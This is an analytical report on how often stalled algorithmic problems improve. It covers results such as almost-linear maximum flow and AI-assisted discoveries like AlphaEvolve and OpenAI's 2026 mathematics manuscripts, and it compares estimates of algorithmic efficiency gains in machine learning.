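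Maximum flow is the largest amount that a network of pipes can carry from one point to another. For a network of m pipes, the fastest algorithm in 1998 needed about √m rounds, each of which went through the whole network, so its running time grew roughly as m^1.5. In 2021 a new method cut the exponent by 1/328, which saves about 4 percent of the time on a network of a million pipes. A year later, *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) reduced the exponent to almost 1. Its algorithm takes slightly more than m rounds, but each round takes almost no time because it sends flow around a single loop of pipes, and a data structure that tracks the changing flow finds a good loop without rereading the network.

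Lengths in a network can be negative if they stand for costs and some links earn money. In 2017 Michael Cohen, Aleksander Mądry, Piotr Sankowski and Adrian Vladu used continuous optimisation to beat the 1989 bound for finding shortest routes in such networks when there are few links per point. Their method takes about m^(10/7) steps, where m is the number of links. Two results from 2020 improved on this with similar methods. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-linear Time* (Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen, 2022) then introduced a much simpler method. It removes a small number of links to split the network into clusters of nearby points, then works through the clusters, adjusting the lengths until none is negative, without changing which routes are shortest.

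When no lengths are negative, the standard method is Edsger Dijkstra's from 1959, which always goes next to the unvisited point nearest the start. It therefore visits the points in order of distance, and sorting n distances by comparison takes n log n steps. But the problem requires only the distances, not their order. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines Dijkstra's method with an older one that updates many points without ordering them, so only a fraction of the points need sorting.

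The last case is about how little memory a computer needs to repeat a calculation, given unlimited time. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) cuts the calculation into blocks and arranges them as a tree, in which each block depends on a few earlier ones. It then evaluates the tree with a 2024 method by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which reuses memory that still holds other data. For a trillion steps, this reduces the memory needed from about 25 billion units to about 6 million, ignoring constant factors. The result holds for machines with linear tapes.

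### Which of them made programs faster

Only the work on negative lengths has led to a clearly faster program. The 2022 algorithm's log⁸ n factor is smaller than √n only above about 10³² points. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023), a follow-up by other researchers, removed almost six of the eight logarithms. If the largest negative length is about as large as n and the constant factors are equal, the new factor is smaller than √n above about 33 million points. *Algorithm Engineering of SSSP With Negative Edge Weights* (2025) reports that a program built on the 2023 version was up to almost 100 times faster than an established method on the hardest type of test network.

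The 2025 shortest-path algorithm can offer little speedup at ordinary sizes. If constant factors are equal, the growth rates imply about 22 million steps for the 2025 algorithm and 23 million for Dijkstra's on a million points with three links each. With four or more links per point, Dijkstra's algorithm needs fewer steps. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) describes the 2025 algorithm as complex and recursive, so its constant factor is probably larger than Dijkstra's.

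The AKS primality test is slower than the usual alternative, the Miller–Rabin test, at every size. Later work reduced its growth rate to about n⁶, or 10¹⁸ steps for a number with 1,000 binary digits. Miller–Rabin makes random checks that take about 10⁹ steps each, and 50 checks leave a chance of error below one in 10³⁰. Programs for comparing networks, such as Brendan McKay's nauty, were already fast on nearly all real examples before Babai's result. Helfgott showed that c in Babai's bound can be 3. If the constant factors are one, this bound is lower than the 1983 bound above about 330,000 points, where both exceed 10⁸⁰⁰ steps.

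Maximum-flow programs still mostly use older methods. For a network with a million links, the new growth rate would give a speedup of up to 1,000 times, but the o(1) in the exponent could easily cancel it. Williams's method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, which makes a calculation far slower.

### How often a stalled problem moves

The family data from textbooks give a rough base rate. Sherry and Thompson calculate that from 1940 to 2019, the average chance that a family moved from the broad n³ class of growth rates to the n² class was 1.55 percent per year, or about 14 percent per decade. For a move from n² to n, it was 0.5 percent per year, or about 5 percent per decade. But these averages include the busy 1970s, and they don't distinguish a family that improved last year from one that has been stuck for 30 years.

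A better estimate uses the last full decade, the 2010s, when Liu reports that 7 percent of families improved, or about eight of the 113. By her count, about 72 families had already reached the best possible growth rate, which leaves about 41 that could still improve. The published data don't give a date for each improvement, but known histories identify four of the likely eight. Matrix multiplication and the comparison of networks had been stuck for at least 20 years. Integer multiplication had improved in 2007 and maximum flow in 1998, so their stalls were shorter. The other four are unidentified, so between two and six families improved after a stall of 20 years or more.

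The rate would be 5 to 15 percent per decade if all 41 families had been stalled, and 10 to 29 percent if only half had been. A middle guess of four improvements among 30 stalled families gives 13 percent.

The numbers for 30-year stalls are too small to separate in this way, so the next table follows seven families with well-documented dates. All seven appear in Algorithm Wiki's *Algorithm Families*, the online list that grew out of the textbook study. The table's last column assumes equal constant factors.

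| Family | Stalled since | Next improvement by 2025 | Gain at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1990 | 2010 | 2% |
| Comparing networks | 1983 | 2015 | none usable |
| Integer multiplication | 1971 | 2007 | none |
| Shortest paths, no negative lengths | 1987 | 2025 | 4% with three links per point |
| Fourier transform | 1965 | none | – |
| Minimising finite-state machines | 1971 | none | – |
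| General-purpose factoring | 1993 | none | – |

All seven families went 20 years without an improvement, and one of them, matrix multiplication, improved in the following decade. For five of the others, a fourth decade has also passed, and three of those five improved during it. The other two of those five went through a fifth decade without an improvement, and one of them through a sixth. Of the 15 decades counted after the first 20 years, four (27 percent) included an improvement.

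That figure is too high, because a list of well-documented stalls contains mostly the ones that ended. A problem with no progress since 1975 produces no headlines, survey articles or prizes. For the same reason, the six cases at the start of this section can't show how often stalls end. The estimate of one in eight suffers less from this bias, because Sherry and Thompson took their algorithm families from textbooks without regard to progress. Textbooks still favour well-studied problems, though, and Sherry and Thompson's list omits some important ones, including primality testing.

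The choice of families also affects the result. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, used 128 families and found a 0.41 percent yearly chance of moving from n² to n, compared with 0.5 percent in the published version. Broad classes hide some advances completely. Babai's algorithm and the one it replaced are both in the class between n³ and exponential growth, so the yearly odds do not include his advance.

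Liu's list of lower bounds probably makes too few problem families look improvable. It gives maximum flow a lower bound of n², where n is the size of the whole input, based on an unproven conjecture, yet the 2022 algorithm takes only slightly more than n steps. The bound most likely belongs to a harder version of the problem. Anyone who relied on it in 2021 would have wrongly concluded that maximum flow had no room for improvement below n². The same conjecture supports the n² bound for sequence alignment, which compares two strings of letters, such as DNA sequences. That conjecture is stronger than the one that OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have refuted, so if they are right, it is false too, and sequence alignment has been stuck since about 1980 rather than solved.

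### What the advances had in common

In three cases, the supposed obstacle applied to only one way of solving the problem. The time needed to sort limits algorithms that visit points in order of distance. Luks's method got stuck on one type of group. For maximum flow, many researchers aimed for nm steps because a list of every path the flow takes can contain about nm entries, but a program can record the flow on each link, which takes only m numbers.

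Most of the new tools came from outside the method that had stalled. Chen and colleagues combined optimisation with a data structure for changing networks. Williams used a result about evaluating trees, a problem theorists had proposed because they expected it to need a lot of memory. None of the six advances depended on new hardware or on less exact answers.

Earlier results also pointed to five of the six advances. A randomised primality test from 1999 already used the rule about polynomials. The first small gain on maximum flow came in 2021, new bounds for negative lengths came in 2017 and 2020, and Cook and Mertz published their method a year before Williams used it. In 2023 a randomised algorithm beat the sorting bound for networks whose links work in both directions. The 2021 gain on maximum flow was only 1/328, but it came from a new kind of data structure that the next year's algorithm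 developed further. The matrix multiplication records of 2010 to 2024 were equally small, but they all refined one existing method and did not lead to the 2026 result. A small gain is therefore a better sign of a coming advance if it comes from a new method.

Once a stall ends, more progress can follow quickly. For shortest paths with negative lengths that don't have to be whole numbers, the Bellman–Ford bound of mn steps stood from the 1950s until 2023, when Jeremy Fineman reduced it to about mn^(8/9). In February 2026, *An n^{2+o(1)} Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* gave a bound of n^{2+o(1)}. For a network of a million points with every pair linked, the count has fallen from 10¹⁸ steps to about 10¹² in under three years, ignoring the o(1).

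### Problems that stayed put

Researchers made no such progress on many other problems that seemed to have just as much room for improvement. Since 1962, the best running time guaranteed for every case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities, has been about n² × 2^n steps. For 50 cities that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. By 2025 nobody had found an algorithm for the general problem that replaces the 2 in 2^n with a smaller number.

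General-purpose factoring has used the number field sieve since the early 1990s. The growth rate of the sieve's running time had not improved by 2025, although much of the world's encryption depended on factoring being hard. John Hopcroft's 1971 method for finding the smallest finite-state machine equivalent to a given one takes n log n steps. Liu found no lower bound for either problem beyond the time it takes to read the input, so a long stall in a heavily used problem doesn't rule out large improvements.

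Progress in reducing memory use has stalled even more widely. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied 118 families and found that nearly 80 percent had never improved the growth rate of their memory use since the first algorithm. In many cases there was little to gain, because 84 percent of the families already need no more working memory than the size of the input. Neglect also contributed, since only 14 percent of the papers introducing an algorithm analysed its memory use. Rome and colleagues list ten families that still need much more memory and expect them to improve once researchers work on them.

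## How large the improvements found by AI search are

Since 2022, AI systems have done some of the work that neglected problems lacked. Some search for a better program or formula, scoring candidates automatically, while others write mathematical proofs. The search systems have mostly made working code a few percent to a few tens of percent faster. The large claimed changes in growth rates come from proof-writing models, and none of those changes has made a program faster yet.

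### Search with an automatic score

A search system needs a task whose answers a computer can grade quickly. AlphaTensor (2022) treated matrix multiplication as a single-player game that starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers, which records which products of entries add up to each entry of the result. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A game that ends after 47 moves therefore gives a correct way to multiply the matrices with 47 multiplications.

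DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time and was scored on both correctness and speed. In one routine for three numbers, a, b and c, earlier steps guarantee that b is no larger than c. The smallest of the three is therefore the smaller of a and b, so one instruction is unnecessary.

AlphaEvolve (2025) works on longer programs, in which the language model Gemini may write hundreds of lines of Python, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Later systems rewrite whole programs. In SATLUTION, released by Nvidia researchers in September 2025, language model agents edit satisfiability solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. A solver's wrong answers are easy to catch because the solver can supply either a satisfying assignment or a proof that none exists, and another program can check either one.

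The table gives results on problems that people had worked on for years. For the last three rows, the old value is set to 100.

| Problem | System | Old value | New value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 matrices, arithmetic modulo 2 | AlphaTensor | 49 multiplications | 47 | 4% fewer |
| 4-by-4 matrices, complex numbers | AlphaEvolve | 49 multiplications | 48 | 2% fewer |
| Matrix multiplication exponent, August 2026 | AlphaEvolve and other methods | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | 0.2% less work at n = 1 million |
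| Sorting exactly 3 numbers | AlphaDev | 18 instructions | 17 | 6% fewer |
| Sorting exactly 5 numbers | AlphaDev | 46 instructions | 42 | 9% fewer |
| Sorting up to 5 numbers | AlphaDev | 115 instructions | 63 | 45% fewer |
| Problems solved from the 2025 satisfiability contest | SATLUTION | about 334 | about 347 | about 4% more |
| Usable capacity of Google's data centres | AlphaEvolve | 100 | 100.7 | 0.7% |
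| Running time of a matrix routine used to train Gemini | AlphaEvolve | 100 | 81 | 23% faster |
| Running time of a GPU routine for language models | AlphaEvolve | 100 | 75 | about 32% faster |

Making one routine much faster can speed up the whole program only slightly. The faster matrix routine cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which implies that the original routine took about 5 percent of that time. DeepMind reported that AlphaDev's routines made a standard C++ sort up to 70 percent faster on very short lists but only 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

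The saving from a better 4-by-4 scheme grows with matrix size, because the scheme is applied repeatedly to smaller blocks. Multiplying 1,024-wide matrices takes five rounds, so using 48 multiplications instead of 49 in each round saves about 10 percent overall. The original 48-multiplication scheme used complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the scheme did not help with real matrices. Within weeks, other researchers found one that works without complex numbers.

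These gains are about as large as one or two years of ordinary progress. Mixed-integer solvers got 22 percent faster each year on fixed hardware between 2001 and 2020, and Gemini's matrix routine had a one-off gain of about the same size. SATLUTION's lead of about 13 problems equals one or two years of progress at the 2008 to 2022 pace. Its agents started from the 2024 solvers and tuned them on the 2024 problems, so the 2025 contest was a fair test.

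### Models that write proofs

A search for a proof has little to guide it, because a proof with one wrong step may be useless. Proof-writing models therefore produce a complete argument, which Lean can check if someone translates it. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues instead have models write the proof in Lean from the start, because arguments in ordinary prose are too unreliable. They describe their work as the first large-scale test of this method on open problems.

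OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, contains results from an internal version of its model Astra. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Several of the ten results set limits. One raises the lower bound on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Another shows that even approximate answers are hard to find for the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. Results like these can show that a field has less room for improvement than people assumed, which a faster program cannot show.

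OpenAI put the total cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, based on the prices it charges for another of its models. Willison (2026) interpreted this as the cost per solution.

### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result and companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

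Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, not counting failed attempts. OpenAI posed about eleven problems for each family it published, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the true cost per family was about $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a few months of a mathematician's salary. The Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

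OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. The claimed complete solutions amount to 6 percent of the problems posed.

The share with Lean proofs is 42 percent according to the repository, but in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), Hindustan Times counted only 127 solved problems with Lean code, or 34 percent of the families. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave 42 percent on 29 November. Outsiders have checked a few results. One repeated the Lean check for the best-known claim, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and several groups reworked the 9/4 bound on matrix multiplication.

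OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. Including the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI repaired, about 2 percent of the total had a known fault within days. This is a minimum, because people had read only a small part of the collection. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

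Mathematicians' opinions of the release vary widely:

- Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without a Lean check.
- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.
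- Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.
- Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that the zeta function result would have earned a human an immediate Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

A mathematician reports in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Papers that are hard to understand take longer to check, which matters most for the 58 percent of results without a Lean proof.

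OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians called the release the beginning of a process of human understanding, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, and has not endorsed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts to write the explanations for the computer science results that followed weeks later, including the claim against the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

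### Large changes in growth rates, small changes in speed

The October manuscript lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by about 0.121, almost 750 times the improvement AlphaEvolve helped find in August. But the new growth rates for matrix multiplication, integer multiplication and 3-SAT have no practical use so far, while AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain in one matrix routine saves Google computation every day.

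This difference follows from how the two kinds of system work. A search that scores programs by running them can only detect improvements at sizes the machine can handle, so it improves constant factors. A proof about growth rates describes what happens as n grows without limit and can ignore constant factors. A practical method with a better growth rate would need both kinds of system, for example a search system that tunes the algorithm from a proof. People tuned Strassen's method in a similar way before it became useful.

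### Overlooked work and flawed papers

Announcements of AI results have often missed earlier work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. AI later helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, but Scientific American reports that it helped mostly by searching the literature.

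The ten results of August 2026 included new proofs, but one was less original than it first appeared. According to Scientific American, its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices is a record only among methods that can be applied recursively to larger matrices. Shmuel Winograd had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Both methods swap the order of factors, which isn't valid when the entries are themselves matrices, so they can't be used recursively.

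People also beat some AI records quickly. For 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2, AlphaTensor lowered the number of multiplications from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 with a search that used no machine learning. Two months after AlphaDev's announcement, Cassio Neri published a routine for sorting three numbers that was shorter and faster than AlphaDev's.

Human work also contains errors. Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood (2026), in *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication*, reported a scheme that lowered the exponent for 6-by-6 matrices from 2.8075 to 2.8016, which would have been slightly better than Strassen's. They later marked the results as flawed and asked readers not to use them, so the table above leaves them out.

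### Which attempts become public

Developers rarely publish their failures. DeepMind is a partial exception, since it reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 percent. But people had chosen those problems because a program could score the answers. Similarly, DeepMind could apply AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling because it had a simulator based on past workloads, without which it would have had to test each candidate rule on real machines.

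OpenAI gave the number of problems posed in October but did not say which ones the model failed to solve. The 372 families also can't be used to count its successes because, according to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45 percent success rate, about five times the October figure, so the rate evidently depends on the choice of problems.

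The model may have chosen some of the questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert belief, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model did choose some, it may have favoured ones it could answer, in which case its success rate would not carry over to problems that people care about.

### What this implies for fields that seem exhausted

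A field can look exhausted because its reputation for difficulty keeps people away. Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard, and that he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A record that stalled for this reason is weak evidence about where the limit is. A system that is cheap to run and works on thousands of problems at once suddenly increases the effort spent on them, and the results can show whether progress stalled because a limit was near or because too few researchers were working on the problem.

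The results so far reduce confidence in limits supported only by decades of failed human attempts. Claimed complete solutions to 6 percent of OpenAI's problems came within weeks, whereas roughly 13 percent of stalled algorithm families improve in a decade. The comparison is loose, because most of the problems were not about algorithms and many of the proofs are unchecked. Proven limits, such as the one on comparison sorting, are unaffected.

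An AI system's failure to improve a result is fairly weak evidence of a limit, because about three hours of computation is a small effort for a hard problem. AlphaEvolve's many ties with the best human results are somewhat more informative, but its language model was trained on the same papers that the record-setters read, so the two searches are not independent. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems that produced no published result would help, especially if OpenAI included how much computation it used on each one.

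The pace of progress in 2026 may also be temporary. If AI systems mostly combine published ideas that nobody had put together, they are working through a backlog, as CPLEX's developers did with cutting planes, and progress will slow once it is gone. The first sign would be a somewhat better model solving few of the problems that the October model left unsolved.

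## Applying the tests to machine learning

The tests for a nearby limit are harder to apply to machine learning than to the older fields, because its record covers only about 14 years and researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has improved.

### The record so far

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it takes to train a neural network to a fixed accuracy in image recognition. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, which beat older methods by a wide margin in 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The table lists the individual records, which OpenAI published. One unit is the work of a machine that does a trillion operations a second for a day.

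| Date | Network | Computation | Gain since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2012 | AlexNet | 3.1 | – |
| Sep 2014 | GoogLeNet | 0.71 | 4.3 times |
| Apr 2017 | MobileNet | 0.28 | 11 times |
| Jul 2017 | ShuffleNet | 0.15 | 21 times |
| Jun 2018 | ShuffleNet v2 | 0.12 | 25 times |
| May 2019 | EfficientNet | 0.069 | 44 times |

Whether progress appears to have slowed depends on where the periods end. Dividing the history at GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet gives yearly gains of 90, 75 and 50 percent, which looks like a clear slowdown. Dividing it at GoogLeNet and MobileNet, which came out eleven weeks before ShuffleNet, gives 90, 43 and 94 percent. Six records are too few to show whether the rate was changing.

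*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The computation needed to predict the text equally well halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. The 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. In an account by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the researchers say their method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

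Newer estimates use scores on such tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, gives the results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The main method yields about sixfold progress a year, ranging from 2- to 50-fold across model families, and a simpler statistical fit to the same data yields 20-fold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His own guess, which includes the further training that models get after learning to predict text, is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

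Aaron Scher's estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is higher still. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher listed the models that reached the level with less computation than any before them, and fitted a line to the list. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The estimate is for catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a stronger one.

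Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the method was unreliable. The slowest level in Scher's main table improved twofold a year and the fastest 30,000-fold, and each line rests on between two and eight models. Shah added that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks. Scher replied that the scatter rules out a precise figure but that most levels still improved much faster than threefold a year. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that computation at one level would fall 13-fold over the year to September 2026.

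The most recent estimate is much lower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency on ten fairly easy benchmarks rose 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | accuracy on images | 1.7 times | – |
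| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | accuracy of text prediction | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | score on a combined scale | 6 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16 or 60 times, best guess 20 | 2–200 |
| Patel and Han | ten benchmarks, small models | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 |

The last range covers only experimental noise, so it understates the estimate's uncertainty. Agreement between estimates can also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of three- or fourfold a year, but one concerns training, another is based on the falling price of using models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

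### A fixed target: the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with a fixed target. Entrants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The record goes to the program that reaches a given prediction error on a set of web text in the least time. The times below come from METR (2026), from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and, for the last row, from a social media post by Wang (2026). The yearly rates calculated from only a few months are rough.

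| Date | Record | Gain since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | – |
| Jan 2025 | about 3 min | 58 times |
| Jul 2025 | about 3 min | none |
| about Oct 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 2.7 times |
| Mar 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 3.2 times |
| Jun 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 1.5 times |

The record time fell by more than half in the eleven months after the summer of 2025, but anyone who fitted a curve that summer would have concluded that progress had ended. One commenter on the post about the record had thought the contest was saturated after the first 15-fold gain.

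The early gains were so large because entrants started with a backlog of published ideas. METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI model. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Nearly all of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, used ideas that were taken directly or adapted, while a third of the later records used new ideas. The first 20 records cut training time by an average of 13 percent each, and the next 57 by only 1.3 percent each.

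The series slowed sharply once and has shown no clear trend since. The low rate in the last row covers only three months. METR also warns that the list contains only successful attempts, so it doesn't show how much effort each gain took.

Over a longer period, the rate for small models is modest. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach of MIT tracked the computation needed for a GPT-2-sized model from 2019 to 2026 and found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with the training text held fixed. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the program the speedrun started from, as saying that the cost of training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years. That is 2.5-fold a year, but it includes cheaper hardware, which Gundlach puts at about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Without the hardware, the gain would be about 1.8-fold a year, though that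 still includes better training text.

### Why the gain depends on the size of the model

Small models have thus improved by about 1.6-fold a year, while most estimates based on published language models are threefold or more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT looked for the reason for this gap by training old and new designs themselves. They replaced one part of a small modern Transformer at a time with its older equivalent, such as an earlier rule for adjusting the network during training, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

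Most parts gave less than a twofold gain. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading type of language network before Transformers appeared in 2017. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Published estimates for better text and other improvements that they didn't test raise the total to about 76-fold, compared with the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

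They found much of the missing gain when they varied model size, training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

An advantage that grows in this way becomes very large at the size of commercial models. Suppose a new design is 8 times as efficient as the old one in a small test, and its advantage doubles whenever the training run gets ten times bigger. After six such increases, it is 512 times as efficient, with no change to the design. Gundlach and colleagues extend the measured lines to about 10²² operations, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient.

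A second change also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing extra computation between a bigger model and more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the rule gave too little to text, and that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well for small models, but by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale multiply the gain by another 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The statistical estimate is still 6.5 times higher, perhaps because of better text or small innovations not counted here.

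The choice of baseline can therefore create a trend or remove it. For example, in a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts (only part of the network works on each token), the efficiency advantage over LSTMs trained on the same budgets rises by 63 percent a year, but the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which shows no progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the constant twofold gain, citing two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with scale. One puts it at 7 times for runs of 10²² operations and the other at 20 times for runs of 10²⁰. If those studies are right, later progress also looks fast when measured against ordinary Transformers.

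The main weakness of the MIT result is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 models the result is applied to. Developers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might keep up better than the extrapolation suggests. Training an LSTM with a modern compute budget would test this directly, like running an old chess engine on a new computer, but it would be expensive and would probably produce a model with little practical use.

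Scale can also shrink a gain. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Forethought cites a study in which strict filtering of the training text helps small models but hurts at large training budgets. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models can therefore reject an important design and adopt a useless one.

### The five causes of a slowdown

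No known lower bound is close enough to explain a slowdown in machine learning. The entropy of text limits how well any model can predict it, but it does not set a minimum on the computation needed to learn to predict that well. The lowest possible error is also uncertain. The value Gundlach and colleagues use, 1.9 on their scale, is an estimate rather than a proven minimum.

A single method does dominate, since nearly all large language models are Transformers. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Later changes to the design barely affected how the error falls as training runs grow. The laser method for matrix multiplication has a similar record after 1990, with one large step followed by small refinements. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend on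 finding new architectures. But large gains have also come from changes other than network design. The researchers cite an estimate that training models to reason through a problem before answering helped about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation, though such models cost more to use.

Effort is rising quickly, so a shortage of researchers could not explain a slowdown now. A more likely problem is that steady progress needs ever more effort. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes a version of the contest in which entrants may change little besides the training rule. AI agents reduced the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2 percent, after about 10,000 runs over two weeks that used 14,000 GPU-hours. If budgets for such searches stopped growing, progress could slow even if no limit were near.

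Most benchmarks saturate and lose their value within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so a flat score on any one of them is weak evidence that models have stopped improving. Combining many benchmarks on a single scale reduces the problem, but developers who tune models to the tests can still make progress look faster than it is. The speedrun may also become less accurate as runs approach one minute, because loading the data and warming up the software take up a larger share of the time. Gundlach recommends counting operations instead. So far the choice of measure has hardly mattered, since improvements other than reducing the number of operations made the speedrun only about 1.1 times faster.

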